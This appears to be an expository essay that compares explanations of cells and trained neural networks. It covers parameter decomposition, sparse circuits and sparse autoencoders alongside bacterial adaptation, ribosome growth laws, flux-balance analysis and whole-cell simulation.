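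They found similar duplication in a language task built from simple commands. In recurrent networks and transformers, some weights were necessary only for particular combinations of commands, even though the same rules covered all the combinations. A network that relearns a rule for each combination may fail to generalise to new ones.

Duplication is less of an obstacle to explaining a network if the copies work the same way. InceptionV1's curve detectors are easier to describe because they are near copies of one another. But a researcher has to discover that two sets of weights are copies, and masks only locate the sets. Trained networks also don't always duplicate mechanisms, since the same induction head can copy any token.

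### Splitting the weights themselves

A mask needs a subtask that the researcher has already chosen. Parameter decomposition, the method behind the count of 205 active pieces mentioned earlier, looks for parts without being told what they should do. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how much of one direction, v, is present in the layer's input and adds that amount of another direction, u, to the output. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can in principle separate computations that share neurons because of superposition, which older ways of splitting a matrix can't do.

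*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) requires the pieces to add up to the original weights, to be as simple as possible, and to be few in number for any one input. The first version of the method, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, was computationally demanding because each piece was as large as the whole network. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that the next version reduced the computation by using simple pieces like those above and training a second network to predict which ones are needed for a given input.

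Bushnaq and colleagues also require the output to stay the same no matter which combination of the supposedly unimportant pieces is removed. This rules out lookup tables, and it also matters when two pieces cancel each other's effect on the output. Removing both changes nothing, so a weaker test might count both as unimportant even though removing either one alone would change the output.

They gave the method room for about four times as many pieces as it used. In the attention layers, a piece typically spanned several heads, which is more evidence that a head is often the wrong unit. As a proof of concept, they used the pieces to rewrite part of the model involved in predicting emotions by hand. Some decompositions still contained pieces with two unrelated functions, one when the measured amount was positive and another when it was negative.

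The pieces are functional modules, because the method defines them by what the output depends on. But the method can't show by itself that a network is modular. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input, and say that a network without modularity couldn't be decomposed at all. The best evidence for modularity is how well the model works without the pieces it supposedly doesn't need. When those pieces were partially removed at random, the model predicted as well as the original had after 27% of its training, compared with 12% when they were all switched off. The model is therefore modular enough to keep much of its ability, but the removed pieces still contribute.

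### Parts that respond together

In *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), Wang, Baker and colleagues group attention heads by whether they respond together, much as biologists group genes into regulatory modules. They measure how each head affects the prediction of each token in a text, using a model with only 3 million parameters and 16 heads.

They do this by making many small random changes to the weights, mostly ones that leave the model's overall performance nearly intact. For each head and token they calculate a susceptibility:

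χ = −Cov(ΔL, ℓ − L).

Here ΔL is the increase in the model's average error L caused by changes to the head's weights, ℓ is the error on this token, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the two quantities tend to rise together. If changes to the head that damage the model overall do even more damage to the prediction of this token, χ is negative and the head probably helps to predict it. If such changes make the token more likely, χ is positive and the head probably suppresses it.

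Each token in its context then has a profile of 16 numbers, one per head, much as a cell has a profile of gene activity. Wang and colleagues mapped the tokens, placing those with similar profiles close together. Word endings, numbers and repeated sequences each occupied their own region, although the profiles contained no labels. Spaces and line breaks formed a separate outgrowth, which revealed that the model had a previously unnoticed mechanism for counting spaces. Models trained from four different random starting points produced similar maps.

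The match with regulatory modules is only rough, because the map sorts pieces of text, and researchers have to infer the groups of heads from it. Earlier work on the same models used susceptibilities to identify the heads of the induction circuit, so the method can find a known group.

The groups are faint, however. At the end of training, a single pattern in which all the heads help or hinder a token together accounted for 95% of the variation in the profiles, so the differences between heads were all in the remaining 5%. In Ota and colleagues' work on haemoglobin, the genes in a program clearly linked to the trait had no average effect of their own. Similarly, heads that respond together may not be the ones that produce the network's behaviour.

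### Hubs and overlap in a model of cells

In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied Geneformer, a transformer that learns from the gene activity of single cells, with genes in place of words. Kendiukhov's earlier map covered only 30 features per layer, chosen because they matched known biology. The new map started from all 4,065 features that a sparse autoencoder found active often enough in one layer. Kendiukhov removed each feature in turn and recorded which features in three later layers changed substantially.

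This produced 1,393,850 links, or 343 per feature on average. Each layer has about 4,600 features, so that is roughly 2.5% of the possible links. The map is sparse but still far too large to read. Eight of the 20 features with the most links matched no known biological process, and the earlier selection would have missed them.

Kendiukhov emphasises the hubs, the 72 features (1.8%) with more than 1,000 links each. But no feature had more than 2,138 links, so the hubs together account for between 5% and 11% of all links. Hubs matter more in *E. coli*, where the transcription factor Crp alone accounts for about a tenth of the known interactions.

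The other main finding is what Kendiukhov calls redundancy, in which removing features together has less effect than the sum of removing each alone. Removing two features from the same biological pathway had 74% of the summed effect, and removing three had 59%. Of 5,000 effects of removing three features, only seven were clearly larger than the sum.

A geneticist might interpret it differently. If two genes back each other up, losing either one has little effect, but losing both has a large effect, greater than the sum of the separate losses. If they are successive steps in one process, losing one stops the process, and losing the other as well adds nothing. Geneformer's features behave more like successive steps, or like overlapping descriptions of the same thing, than like backups.

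This overlap could be evidence for functional modules, but only if features from different pathways overlap less. Kendiukhov tested one such combination, of features for DNA repair and cell division, and its figure was 56%, lower than the average within pathways. Those two processes are closely related in real cells, so one test isn't enough to tell, and the overlap doesn't yet show where one module ends and another begins.

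### Experts

Some networks are modular because engineers built them that way. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain several subnetworks, called experts, and a small network called a router selects which experts process each token. Salatiello writes such a model as f(x) = g(r(x)), where r selects the active modules for input x and g combines their outputs.

The experts are structural modules by construction. They also make a computation easier to trace, because an expert that the router didn't choose can't have affected the result. But training adjusts the router to improve predictions, not to give each expert a recognisable function, so the design doesn't guarantee functional modules. An expert's contribution may also depend on which others are active, and a layer that uses eight of its 64 experts at a time has about 4.4 billion possible combinations.

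Each expert in a mixture-of-experts model is still hard to interpret. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, point out that almost all the weights in such a model are nonzero. They suggest that using only some experts at a time might still reduce the need for superposition, but they haven't tested this.

### Charging for connections

Researchers can also add the missing penalty on long connections. In 2023 Ziming Liu and colleagues proposed brain-inspired modular training, which gives each neuron a position in an imaginary space and penalises connections according to their strength and length. About every 200 training steps, the method also swaps neurons if that would shorten the connections, so neurons that work together can end up side by side.

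Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether this training method makes circuits easier to find. The network classified handwritten digits, and Nainani searched it for neurons that detect closed loops, using pairs such as 8 and 3 that differ mainly in whether their loops are closed. Nainani reports that the search was faster and found better, smaller circuits than in networks trained without the full method. However, digit classification is a very easy task, so the result is little evidence about language models.

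Gao and colleagues at OpenAI imposed a stricter limit on language models. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the usual result of training as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher". Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The sparsest models kept only about one weight in 1,000. The researchers then chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

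The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine links. Early in the model, one neuron detects quotation marks and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the current position, which determines the closing mark. When Gao and colleagues froze every other node at its average activity, the circuit still did the task. When they removed only the circuits, the model did much worse on the tasks.

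These circuits are functional modules but not very good structural ones. The main components of the string circuit have 41 links, but the circuit uses only nine of them, and the rest connect the components to other parts of the model. Six channels at the centre of a circuit that counts nested brackets have 283 links to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace that circuit without first choosing a task.

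However, the bracket circuit can be used to predict when the model will fail, which is a demanding test. The model has to close a list with either one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a list within a list. This should fail on long text, because the average falls as the text gets longer. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 in 10 tokens but only 0.05 in 40, which is less than the 0.1 that a single bracket gives in 10 tokens. When Gao and colleagues tried long nested lists, the model did leave out the second bracket.

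Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists, so they may use a similar mechanism without keeping it in a small, separate circuit. Other mechanisms could also cause this mistake.

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Reducing the number of nonzero weights makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model wider improves this trade-off, but the researchers haven't managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They picked the three circuits they studied closely because those looked simple, and each took about a day of work.

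Later work suggests that the difference from ordinary models extends to single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined several models and found explanations for a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights in sparse transformers, but not in ordinary ones.

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary, dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with a translator at each layer that converts the activity of one into the activity of the other. They then took a channel in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark, changed its value from double to single, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar change to a channel for lines of code that should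 end in a colon had a weaker effect. They picked both channels by hand, so the experiment shows that some parts of a sparse model can correspond to something in a dense one, but not how many do.

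## Simplified variables and laws for whole cells

Motifs and modules explain a system by dividing it into parts. Some of the best explanations in biology instead describe the whole cell with a few quantities, such as its growth rate or the share of its protein in ribosomes. These quantities summarise thousands of parts and can still be predicted from one another.

### When a summary is enough

Replacing many detailed variables with a few summary variables that still predict each other's behaviour is called coarse-graining. Let x be the complete state of a system, such as the number of every kind of molecule in a cell, and let F be the rule that turns the present state into the next one. A summary X = π(x) throws away most of the detail. It is an exact coarse-graining if there is a rule G, for the summary alone, such that

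π(F(x)) = G(π(x))

for every state x. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) puts this condition into words: running the detailed system and then summarising it must give the same result as summarising it first and then applying the large-scale rule. If the condition holds for one step, it holds for any number of steps. In a cell it holds only approximately.

Suppose a flask contains two strains of bacteria, with *a* cells of the first and *b* of the second, and both strains double every hour. The total, *N* = *a* + *b*, is a coarse-graining because after an hour it will be 2*N* whatever the mixture. If the second strain triples instead, *N* is no longer a coarse-graining. The total after an hour is then 2*a* + 3*b*, which depends on the mixture, so 100 bacteria could become anything from 200 to 300.

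The total's history then matters as well as its present value. If the total rose from 100 to 250 in the past hour, the flask must have started with 50 of each strain, so the next total will be 650. For systems that change partly by chance, *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) gives an exact test: any two detailed states that a summary lumps together must have the same probability of moving to any given other lump. If they don't, according to *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026), there are starting conditions from which the summary's present value isn't enough to predict its future. The same system can have some summaries that pass and others that fail.

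Coarse-graining is more demanding than fitting a curve. A curve through 100, 250 and 650 describes that flask well, but it would be wrong for a flask with a different mixture of strains. Coarse-graining also differs from finding modules, because it groups whole states of the system rather than parts. The total number of bacteria depends on both strains equally, and a cell's total protein depends on every gene that produces protein, so a useful summary can exist in a network with no modules.

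### Exact adaptation

*E. coli*'s steering system shows how little detail a law may need. As explained earlier, integral feedback returns the output y to its resting level y₀ by accumulating the error in a stored quantity, here called u. To follow the return over time, suppose that the output is the stimulus minus the stored quantity, y = s − u, and that

du/dt = k(y − y₀).

If the stimulus jumps by an amount Δ and then stays constant, the output at first jumps by Δ too. After that, only u changes, so dy/dt = −k(y − y₀), and

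y(t) = y₀ + Δe^(−kt).

With k = 0.1 per minute, half the disturbance is gone after seven minutes and 95% after half an hour. The value of k affects how long the output takes to return, but not the level it returns to. This result holds only if the system settles. If u pushed the output up instead of down, y₀ would still be the only possible resting level, but the output would move away from it, with the error growing as e^(kt).

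In *E. coli*, the stored quantity is the number of methyl groups, small chemical tags, on the cell's receptors. Active receptors make the cell tumble. An attractant makes them less active, and methyl groups make them more active. One enzyme, CheR, adds the tags and another, CheB, removes them. *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway*, a chapter of an online course, assumes that CheR works at a constant rate R because it always has more receptors than it can handle, and that CheB acts only on active receptors. If A is the amount of active receptor and M is the total number of tags, then

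dM/dt = R − B × A/(K + A),

where B is CheB's maximum rate and K is the amount of active receptor at which it works half as fast. When M stops changing,

A = KR/(B − R).

The concentration of attractant doesn't appear in this formula, so the cell returns to the same tumbling rate at any concentration. The formula holds only if B is larger than R, since otherwise tags would accumulate until the receptors were full.

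The formula also predicts that the resting level of A depends on the amounts of the enzymes. If B is three times R, A settles at K/2, and doubling the amount of CheR raises it to 2K. The cell should then tumble more often but still return exactly to its new resting level after a disturbance. If CheB also acted on inactive receptors, exact adaptation would need finely matched amounts of the two enzymes, and the match would fail as soon as the attractant concentrations changed.

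Alon, Surette and colleagues tested this in *Robustness in bacterial chemotaxis* (1999) by engineering bacteria whose CheR level they could set. They added a large dose of attractant and recorded the tumbling under a microscope. According to values the course chapter read off their graphs, CheR ranged from 0.4 to 5.7 times its normal level, while the precision of adaptation stayed between 0.82 and 1.16, where 1 is an exact return to the resting rate of tumbling. As CheR increased over this range, adaptation time fell from 22 minutes to one, and the resting rate rose from 0.19 to 0.65 tumbles per second. Cells with no CheR didn't tumble.

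This is stronger evidence than a good fit would be, because Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler had correctly predicted from simulations in 1997 that large changes in the cell's proteins would alter adaptation time but not precision.

Real adaptation isn't perfect, though. Neumann, Vladimirov and colleagues (2014), in *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, measured the system's activity with fluorescent proteins and found that adaptation became less precise as the concentration rose, for every attractant they tried. Each receptor has only four or five places for methyl groups, and once these fill up, the cell can't compensate any further. Simulated bacteria that recovered only about 60% of their activity still climbed towards an attractant almost as fast as those that adapted perfectly, but gathered less tightly at the peak. Precision also varies a good deal between individual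 cells. *Phenotypic diversity and temporal variability in a bacterial signaling network* measured an average of 0.79, with a standard deviation of about 40% of the average.

The derivation also relies on simplifications that may be false. In *Perfect and near perfect adaptation in a model of bacterial chemotaxis*, Mello and Tu question the assumption that CheR works at a constant rate. They studied a fuller model, in which the receptors and three of the Che proteins have 65 states between them, and found six conditions that together make adaptation perfect. One is that attractant binds to receptors much faster than the other reactions proceed. They also found that adaptation is nearly perfect over a much wider range of settings than these conditions allow, partly because the reactions run at very different speeds, so the simple law works better in practice than its assumptions suggest.

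### The cost of growing faster

*E. coli* can double in 20 minutes in a rich broth or take several hours on poor food. It switches many genes on and off to adjust, but the effect on its overall composition is simple. Ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins, are partly made of protein themselves. When better food makes the cells grow faster, the ribosomes' share of total protein rises linearly with the growth rate.

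Scott, Klumpp and colleagues (2014), in *Emergence of robust growth laws from optimal regulation of ribosome synthesis*, derive this line from the fact that ribosomes make all the protein. In steady growth, total protein increases at a rate λ. Suppose ribosomal protein makes up a share φ of the total, a fixed share φ₀ of the total is ribosomal protein that isn't working, and each gram of working ribosomal protein makes γ grams of new protein per hour. Then

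λ = γ(φ − φ₀), or φ = φ₀ + λ/γ.

Scott and colleagues use a φ₀ of 0.07 and a γ of 5.9 per hour. A cell that doubles every two hours has a λ of ln 2/2, or about 0.35 per hour, so about 13% of its protein should be ribosomal. For a cell that doubles every half hour, the share should be about 30%.

A different line appears when an antibiotic slows the ribosomes down. The ribosomal share then rises as growth slows. To explain both lines, Scott and colleagues divide the cell's protein into three parts: ribosomes and the proteins that assist them, metabolic proteins that supply the raw materials, and a remainder whose share is fixed. The first two share 55% of the total, so more of one means less of the other. If each gram of metabolic protein supplies enough material for ν grams of new protein per hour, then

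λ = ν(0.55 − φ).

In steady growth, supply must match use, and combining the two equations gives

λ = 0.48 × γν/(γ + ν).

With the model's value for rich food, ν = 5.8 per hour, a cell should double in about 30 minutes and have 31% of its protein in ribosomes. If an antibiotic halves each ribosome's speed, growth falls by only a third, because the cell raises the ribosomal share to 39%.

The equation also predicts how much making a useless protein slows growth. If that protein takes up 12% of the total and the fixed part stays the same, the 0.48 drops to 0.36, so growth should fall by a quarter. Physics Today's *Cell growth, gene expression, and their interdependence* (2011) reports that the model, which Terence Hwa and colleagues had published the year before, passed their tests on mutants with slow ribosomes and on mutants that made large amounts of a useless protein. Hwa compared the model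 to Ohm's law, which engineers use to design circuits without knowing how electrons move through a metal.

The pattern is well established. *An optimal regulation of fluxes dictates microbial growth* combined data from 26 studies of *E. coli* over 55 years and found them highly consistent. *Invariant Distribution of Promoter Activities in Escherichia coli* separately measured gene activity and found that the share devoted to ribosomal genes rose linearly from 7% at 0.1 divisions per hour to 30% at 0.7. *Quantitative proteomic analysis reveals a simple strategy of global resource allocation* (Hui, Silverman and colleagues, 2015) showed that the rest of the cell's protein divides into a few sectors, each of which also grows or shrinks linearly with the growth rate.

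These sectors group proteins together, much as modules do. They are a coarse-graining because their shares are enough to predict growth, without any knowledge of which proteins are in them or how those proteins interact. Because the growth laws leave out these details, they also don't show how a cell sets the right shares. Scott and colleagues propose that the cell monitors its stock of amino acids, the building blocks of protein. If amino acids accumulate, supply exceeds use and the cell makes more ribosomes. The researchers argue that this strategy would produce the same laws whatever molecules carried it out.

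The straight line fails when growth is very slow, where cells have more ribosomes than it predicts (Meghrazi and Otto, 2026, *Bridging energy and proteome allocation models allows prediction of the resource cost*). Meghrazi and Otto also point out that the original explanation wrongly assumed ribosomes always work at the same speed. Ribosome speed falls to about half its maximum as growth approaches zero. If nothing else changed, this slowdown should bend the line in a way nobody observes, so the law is more reliable than the first explanation for it.

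Part of the answer may be that cells have to replace proteins that break down. Replacing them takes a small fraction of a fast-growing cell's output but most of the output of a cell that is barely growing. Meghrazi and Otto's own model includes breakdown, recycling and the energy a cell needs to maintain itself. It predicts that with better food, building an extra structure becomes a greater burden on a cell, while using extra energy becomes a smaller one.

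### Balancing the books of metabolism

Biologists know the reactions of metabolism much better than they know how fast each one runs. Flux-balance analysis avoids the missing rates by using conservation of mass. Let v be the list of all reaction rates, and let S be a table showing how many molecules of each substance each reaction makes or uses up. If no substance inside the cell is accumulating or running out, then

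Sv = 0.

Many sets of rates satisfy this equation. The method adds limits on what the cell can take in and assumes that the cell maximises something, usually growth. It then calculates the best set of rates.

In a made-up example, a cell can take in up to 10 units of sugar and 30 of oxygen an hour. Burning a unit of sugar uses 6 units of oxygen and yields 20 units of energy. Fermenting it uses no oxygen but yields only 2. If growth is proportional to energy, the cell grows fastest when it burns 5 units of sugar and ferments the other 5, which yields 110 units of energy. To predict the effect of deleting a gene, a biologist sets the rate of its reaction to zero and repeats the calculation. Without burning, the cell ferments all the sugar and gets 20 units of energy, so growth falls by 82%. Without fermentation it gets 100, so growth falls by only 9%, and without either it dies.

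Flux-balance analysis keeps every reaction, so it doesn't summarise the cell in fewer variables. It also predicts a steady state rather than what the cell will do next. It is simple because it leaves out reaction speeds and gene regulation, and it covers only metabolism. Biologists have published such an analysis for the minimal cell JCVI-syn3A. *Kinetic Modeling of the Genetic Information Processes in a Minimal Cell* assigns 143 of that cell's 452 protein-coding genes to metabolism and transport, so about two-thirds of the genes are outside the method's main subject.

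The assumption that cells maximise growth is also uncertain. *Proteome efficiency of metabolic pathways in Escherichia coli increases along the nutrient* points out that if it were strictly true, every protein would be at the lowest level that could support the cell's growth rate. Evolution could instead have favoured cells that keep some protein in reserve for a change in conditions. The assumption is even harder to justify for a mutant that has just lost a gene in the laboratory, because selection has had no chance to adjust it to the loss.

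### Good predictions from unknown numbers

Most models of cell processes have many parameters, such as reaction rates, that nobody has measured. In 2007, Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues showed in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* why such models can sometimes make predictions anyway. The models' behaviour depends strongly on a few combinations of parameters and hardly at all on the rest, a property the researchers call sloppiness.

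Two decaying substances are enough to show the effect. Suppose an instrument measures only their total,

y(t) = e^(−k₁t) + e^(−k₂t),

and both rates are 1. If both rise to 1.2, the total changes by as much as 0.13, compared with a starting value of 2. But if one rises to 1.2 and the other falls to 0.8, the total never changes by more than about 0.02. The measurements therefore determine the average of the two rates quite well and the difference between them very poorly. An instrument with an error of 0.03 would easily detect the first change and miss the second.

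To measure sloppiness, Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated a matrix of second derivatives,

Hᵢⱼ = ∂²χ²/∂(log θᵢ)∂(log θⱼ),

where the θs are the parameters and χ² is the average squared change in the model's behaviour. Each eigenvalue of H shows how strongly the behaviour responds to one combination of parameters. For the two decaying substances with rates of 1.2 and 0.8, the larger eigenvalue is about 34 times the smaller one. With rates of 1.05 and 0.95, it is more than 500 times as large.

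They did this for 17 published models, including ones of cell division, daily rhythms and metabolism. The models had from about ten to more than 200 parameters. In all but one, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest, so the least important combination of parameters had to change over 1,000 times as much as the most important one to have the same effect on the model's behaviour.

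One of the models describes how rat cells respond to growth factors. Its builders fitted its 48 parameters to 68 measurements from 14 experiments. Every parameter remained uncertain by a factor of more than 50, but the fit had determined the few combinations of parameters that mattered for the model's predictions. The model could therefore predict precisely how the cells would respond to interventions, and experiments confirmed some of these predictions.

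Measuring the parameters one by one works much less well, because even a single imprecise value can shift an important combination and spoil the predictions. More data of the same kind doesn't determine the parameters precisely either. Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated that even with 100 ideal measurements for every parameter, each accurate to 10%, many parameters in most of the models would still be uncertain by more than 100%. They recommend concentrating on predictions, and *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* (Gutenkunst, Casey and colleagues, 2007) argues for stating how uncertain each prediction is.

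Sloppiness doesn't guarantee that every prediction will be good, because an intervention can increase the importance of a combination of parameters that hardly mattered before. Suppose we remove the second substance in the example. The amount of the first left at time 2 is 0.09 if its rate is 1.2 and 0.20 if its rate is 0.8, although the two cases were almost impossible to tell apart before the removal.

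Sloppiness does not provide an explanation either. A sloppy model has few effective variables, but someone still has to find a way to describe them. The important combinations usually mix many parameters, so they rarely correspond to anything a biologist would recognise, and the eigenvalues are spread so evenly that there is no obvious cutoff below which combinations can be ignored.

### Simulating everything

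Another approach is to model the cell without any summary, which in the notation above means trying to write down F. According to *Dynamics of chromosome organization in a minimal bacterial cell*, the goal of a whole-cell model is to compute how the state of an entire cell changes over time from the physical and chemical interactions inside it.

Jonathan Karr and colleagues published the first whole-cell model in 2012, for *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with very few genes. *Construction of Multiscale Genome-Scale Metabolic Models* reports that they simulated 128 cells, and that the results agreed with experiments on how long the cells take to divide, what they are made of and which genes are active. Biologists have since started building similar models of *E. coli* and yeast.

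Much of the recent work concerns JCVI-syn3A. Zaida Luthey-Schulten and colleagues built a model of its chemical reactions inside a realistic cell shape taken from electron microscope images. *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering* reports that 98% of the metabolic reactions had support from experiments or from what biologists know about the genes, and that the model generally reproduced experimental results. It also shows how the cell divides its energy among tasks, and how imbalances that develop during the cell's life slow the reading of genes and the making of proteins.

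Other groups are adding physical detail. *Dynamics of chromosome organization* models the cell's chromosome, which has 543,000 DNA letter pairs, using one particle for every ten pairs. *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell* (Stevens, Grünewald and colleagues, 2023) describes how to assemble a model of the whole cell to simulate how its molecules move. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* (2026) presents a model with 7,193 proteins, 554 RNA structures and 34,693 small molecules. The model is half as wide as a real cell, with about an eighth of the volume, to save computation.

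Some of the agreement with experiment is less impressive than it sounds, because *Kinetic Modeling of the Genetic Information Processes* uses measured amounts of protein to guide its simulation of how the cell makes protein. Realistic protein amounts in the simulation are therefore partly an input. Simulations also can't include what a gene does if its function is unknown. If the simulated cell fails where the real one survives, we can infer that something is missing, but not what the missing gene does.

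The larger problem is that even a perfect simulation would be nearly as complicated as the cell, so by itself it would explain no more than Jonas and Kording's working simulation of the 6502 chip did. Simulations are most useful for finding explanations, because researchers can change any molecule, repeat an experiment thousands of times and check whether the current values of a proposed summary predict its later values. Researchers found the energy imbalances in the minimal cell by studying a simulation.

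### Predicting what a gene does

If biologists can't simulate every reaction, they might instead train a neural network to predict the effects of changing a gene. Several groups have trained large models on the gene activity of millions of single cells. One of these is Geneformer, whose features Kendiukhov mapped. Researchers hope such a model learns enough about how genes affect one another to predict the results of experiments nobody has done.

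Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five of these large models and two other deep-learning models. Their first test used data from human leukaemia cells in which other researchers had raised the activity of 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single changes and half the pairs, then predicted the activity of the 1,000 most active genes for the remaining pairs.

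The main competitor was a rule that adds up the effects of the two single changes:

predicted activity = activity with A changed + activity with B changed − normal activity.

The measurements are logarithms, so if changing A doubles a gene's activity and changing B triples it, the rule predicts that changing both will increase it sixfold. It can't predict any interaction between A and B. All seven deep models nevertheless made substantially larger errors than this rule.

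Changing two genes together sometimes does more or less than the sum of the separate effects. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 of these surprising cases among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, or about 4%. No model identified them better than a rule that always predicts no change from normal. For most genes, three of the models gave almost the same prediction whichever genes the experimenters had changed.

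A second test used genes that had not been altered in any of the training data. None of the models consistently beat the average of all the changes in the training data, a prediction that uses no information about the gene in question. A simple linear model trained on the same kind of experiment in a different type of cell did better. Data on the effects of interventions improved predictions considerably, but data on millions of undisturbed cells added little.

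Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, all from cancer cells, and three of the large models weren't designed for this task. But other tests gave similar results. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, found that a simple method beat the best deep models. In *Systema*, simple averages did about as well as three leading methods on ten datasets.

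The 2026 evidence is more mixed. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* notes that several newer benchmarks use measures on which the large models do outperform the simple methods. It treats the question as open and adds that the right measure depends on what the prediction is for. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* covers a related task, predicting how a new group of cells will respond to a stimulus that researchers have already tried on other groups. It reports that a method with no neural network matched or outperformed deep models on four datasets.

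The additive rule is very short, and it does well because most pairs of genes in these experiments didn't interact much. The results therefore don't mean that the effects of genes are hopelessly complicated. But the rule leaves the hard part unexplained, because the effect of each single change has to be measured first and the rule doesn't account for the 4% of cases in which the combination matters.

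### What the successes share

The growth laws and flux-balance analysis both rest on conservation. A cell can't use material it hasn't taken in, and it can't raise the ribosomal share of its protein without lowering another share. These limits apply however many genes are involved and however they are connected, so the derivation of the growth laws would be the same for a cell with ten times as many genes.

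Integral feedback allows a different kind of simplicity. It keeps one quantity steady by letting others change to compensate for a disturbance, so it gives reason to expect a law only for the steady quantity. In Alon and colleagues' experiment, precision hardly changed while adaptation time varied 22-fold. A biologist who had studied adaptation time would have found that it depended on the details of the cell.

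Selection matters too, because cells that allocate their protein poorly grow more slowly and lose out to others. It is probably the weakest of the three supports, because flux-balance analysis depends on selection having brought cells close to the fastest possible growth, and it is unclear how close real cells come.

These laws also tend to fail when the conditions that produce them no longer hold. Adaptation becomes imprecise when the receptors have no room for more methyl groups. The line for ribosomes bends when much of the cell's output goes to replacing old protein, which the simple derivation ignores. Knowing why a law holds therefore helps predict when it will fail, which a fitted curve can't do.

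The tests on gene changes required predictions of 1,000 separate activities, and no conservation law or known feedback loop fixes most of them individually. If almost every gene slightly affects almost every trait, as in the omnigenic model, many of those activities may have no short explanation of their own. The successful laws describe quantities that biologists picked because they already looked regular. Researchers had measured the straight line for ribosomes decades before anyone used it to predict how much making a useless protein slows growth. The successes show that a cell with thousands of interacting genes can follow a law with three or four numbers, but they are a poor guide to how many of its other behaviours follow such simple laws.

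## Simplified variables and laws for trained networks

The growth laws of *E. coli* make it possible to predict a few quantities from one another without a list of the cell's proteins. Researchers have also proposed several kinds of summary for trained networks, from lists of active features to a single figure for average error. A summary is easier to test in a network than in a cell, because researchers can discard the details it leaves out halfway through a calculation and run the rest without them.

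### What a list of features leaves out

A sparse autoencoder summarises a layer's activity as a short list of features and their strengths. If the list holds everything the later layers use, the model's predictions should stay the same when researchers replace the original activity with a version rebuilt from the list. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, tested this on OpenAI's GPT-4, using an autoencoder that draws its lists from 16 million features. With the rebuilt activity, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% as much computation.

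The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on the usual measure, which compares the increase in error from using the reconstruction with the increase from setting the layer's activity to zero, which ruins the model. If the normal error is 2, the error with zeros is 12 and the error with the reconstruction is 2.2, the score is 98%. Yet in Bushnaq and colleagues' small model, a rise of about 0.2 was enough to reduce performance to its level after 12% of training.

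*ScopeSAE* (2026), however, reports that its reconstructions gave a lower prediction error than the original activity when they used 56 or more features at a time. A reconstruction that improves the predictions has still changed the computation, because a faithful summary should reproduce a model's mistakes as well as its successes.

Larger dictionaries explain more of a network's activity, but only up to a limit. According to the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 results, a dictionary of a million features with 32 active at a time leaves about 36% of the variation in activity unexplained. By the same formula, 16 million features leave about 30% unexplained, and even an unlimited number would leave about 20%.

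*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) split each reconstruction error into a part that a linear formula could predict from the original activity and a part that it couldn't. The predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, which suggests that it contained features the smaller dictionaries had missed. In the middle layers, the other part stayed roughly constant over a wide range of dictionary sizes, as long as the number of active features stayed the same. A new autoencoder trained on this second part produced features that were harder to interpret. Leaving this part out raised the model's prediction error in proportion to the part's size, so the model still uses whatever it contains.

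The share of variation explained can itself mislead. In the middle layers of many language models, a few enormous values draw attention heads towards particular tokens, and these values can depend very little on the text. They put between 70% and 99.9% of all the variation in activity along a single direction. If an autoencoder gets that direction right, then

share missed elsewhere ≈ share missed overall ÷ (1 − w),

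where w is the direction's share of the variation. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that their autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model, explained 99.96% of the variation overall but missed 33% of it outside the dominant direction.

The dominant direction also produced features that looked important but depended on the autoencoder's random start. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no match when Delisle and Tan retrained the autoencoder from a different random start. When they removed the dominant direction before training, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred in the affected models. Across whole dictionaries, however, only 44% to 68% of features recurred.

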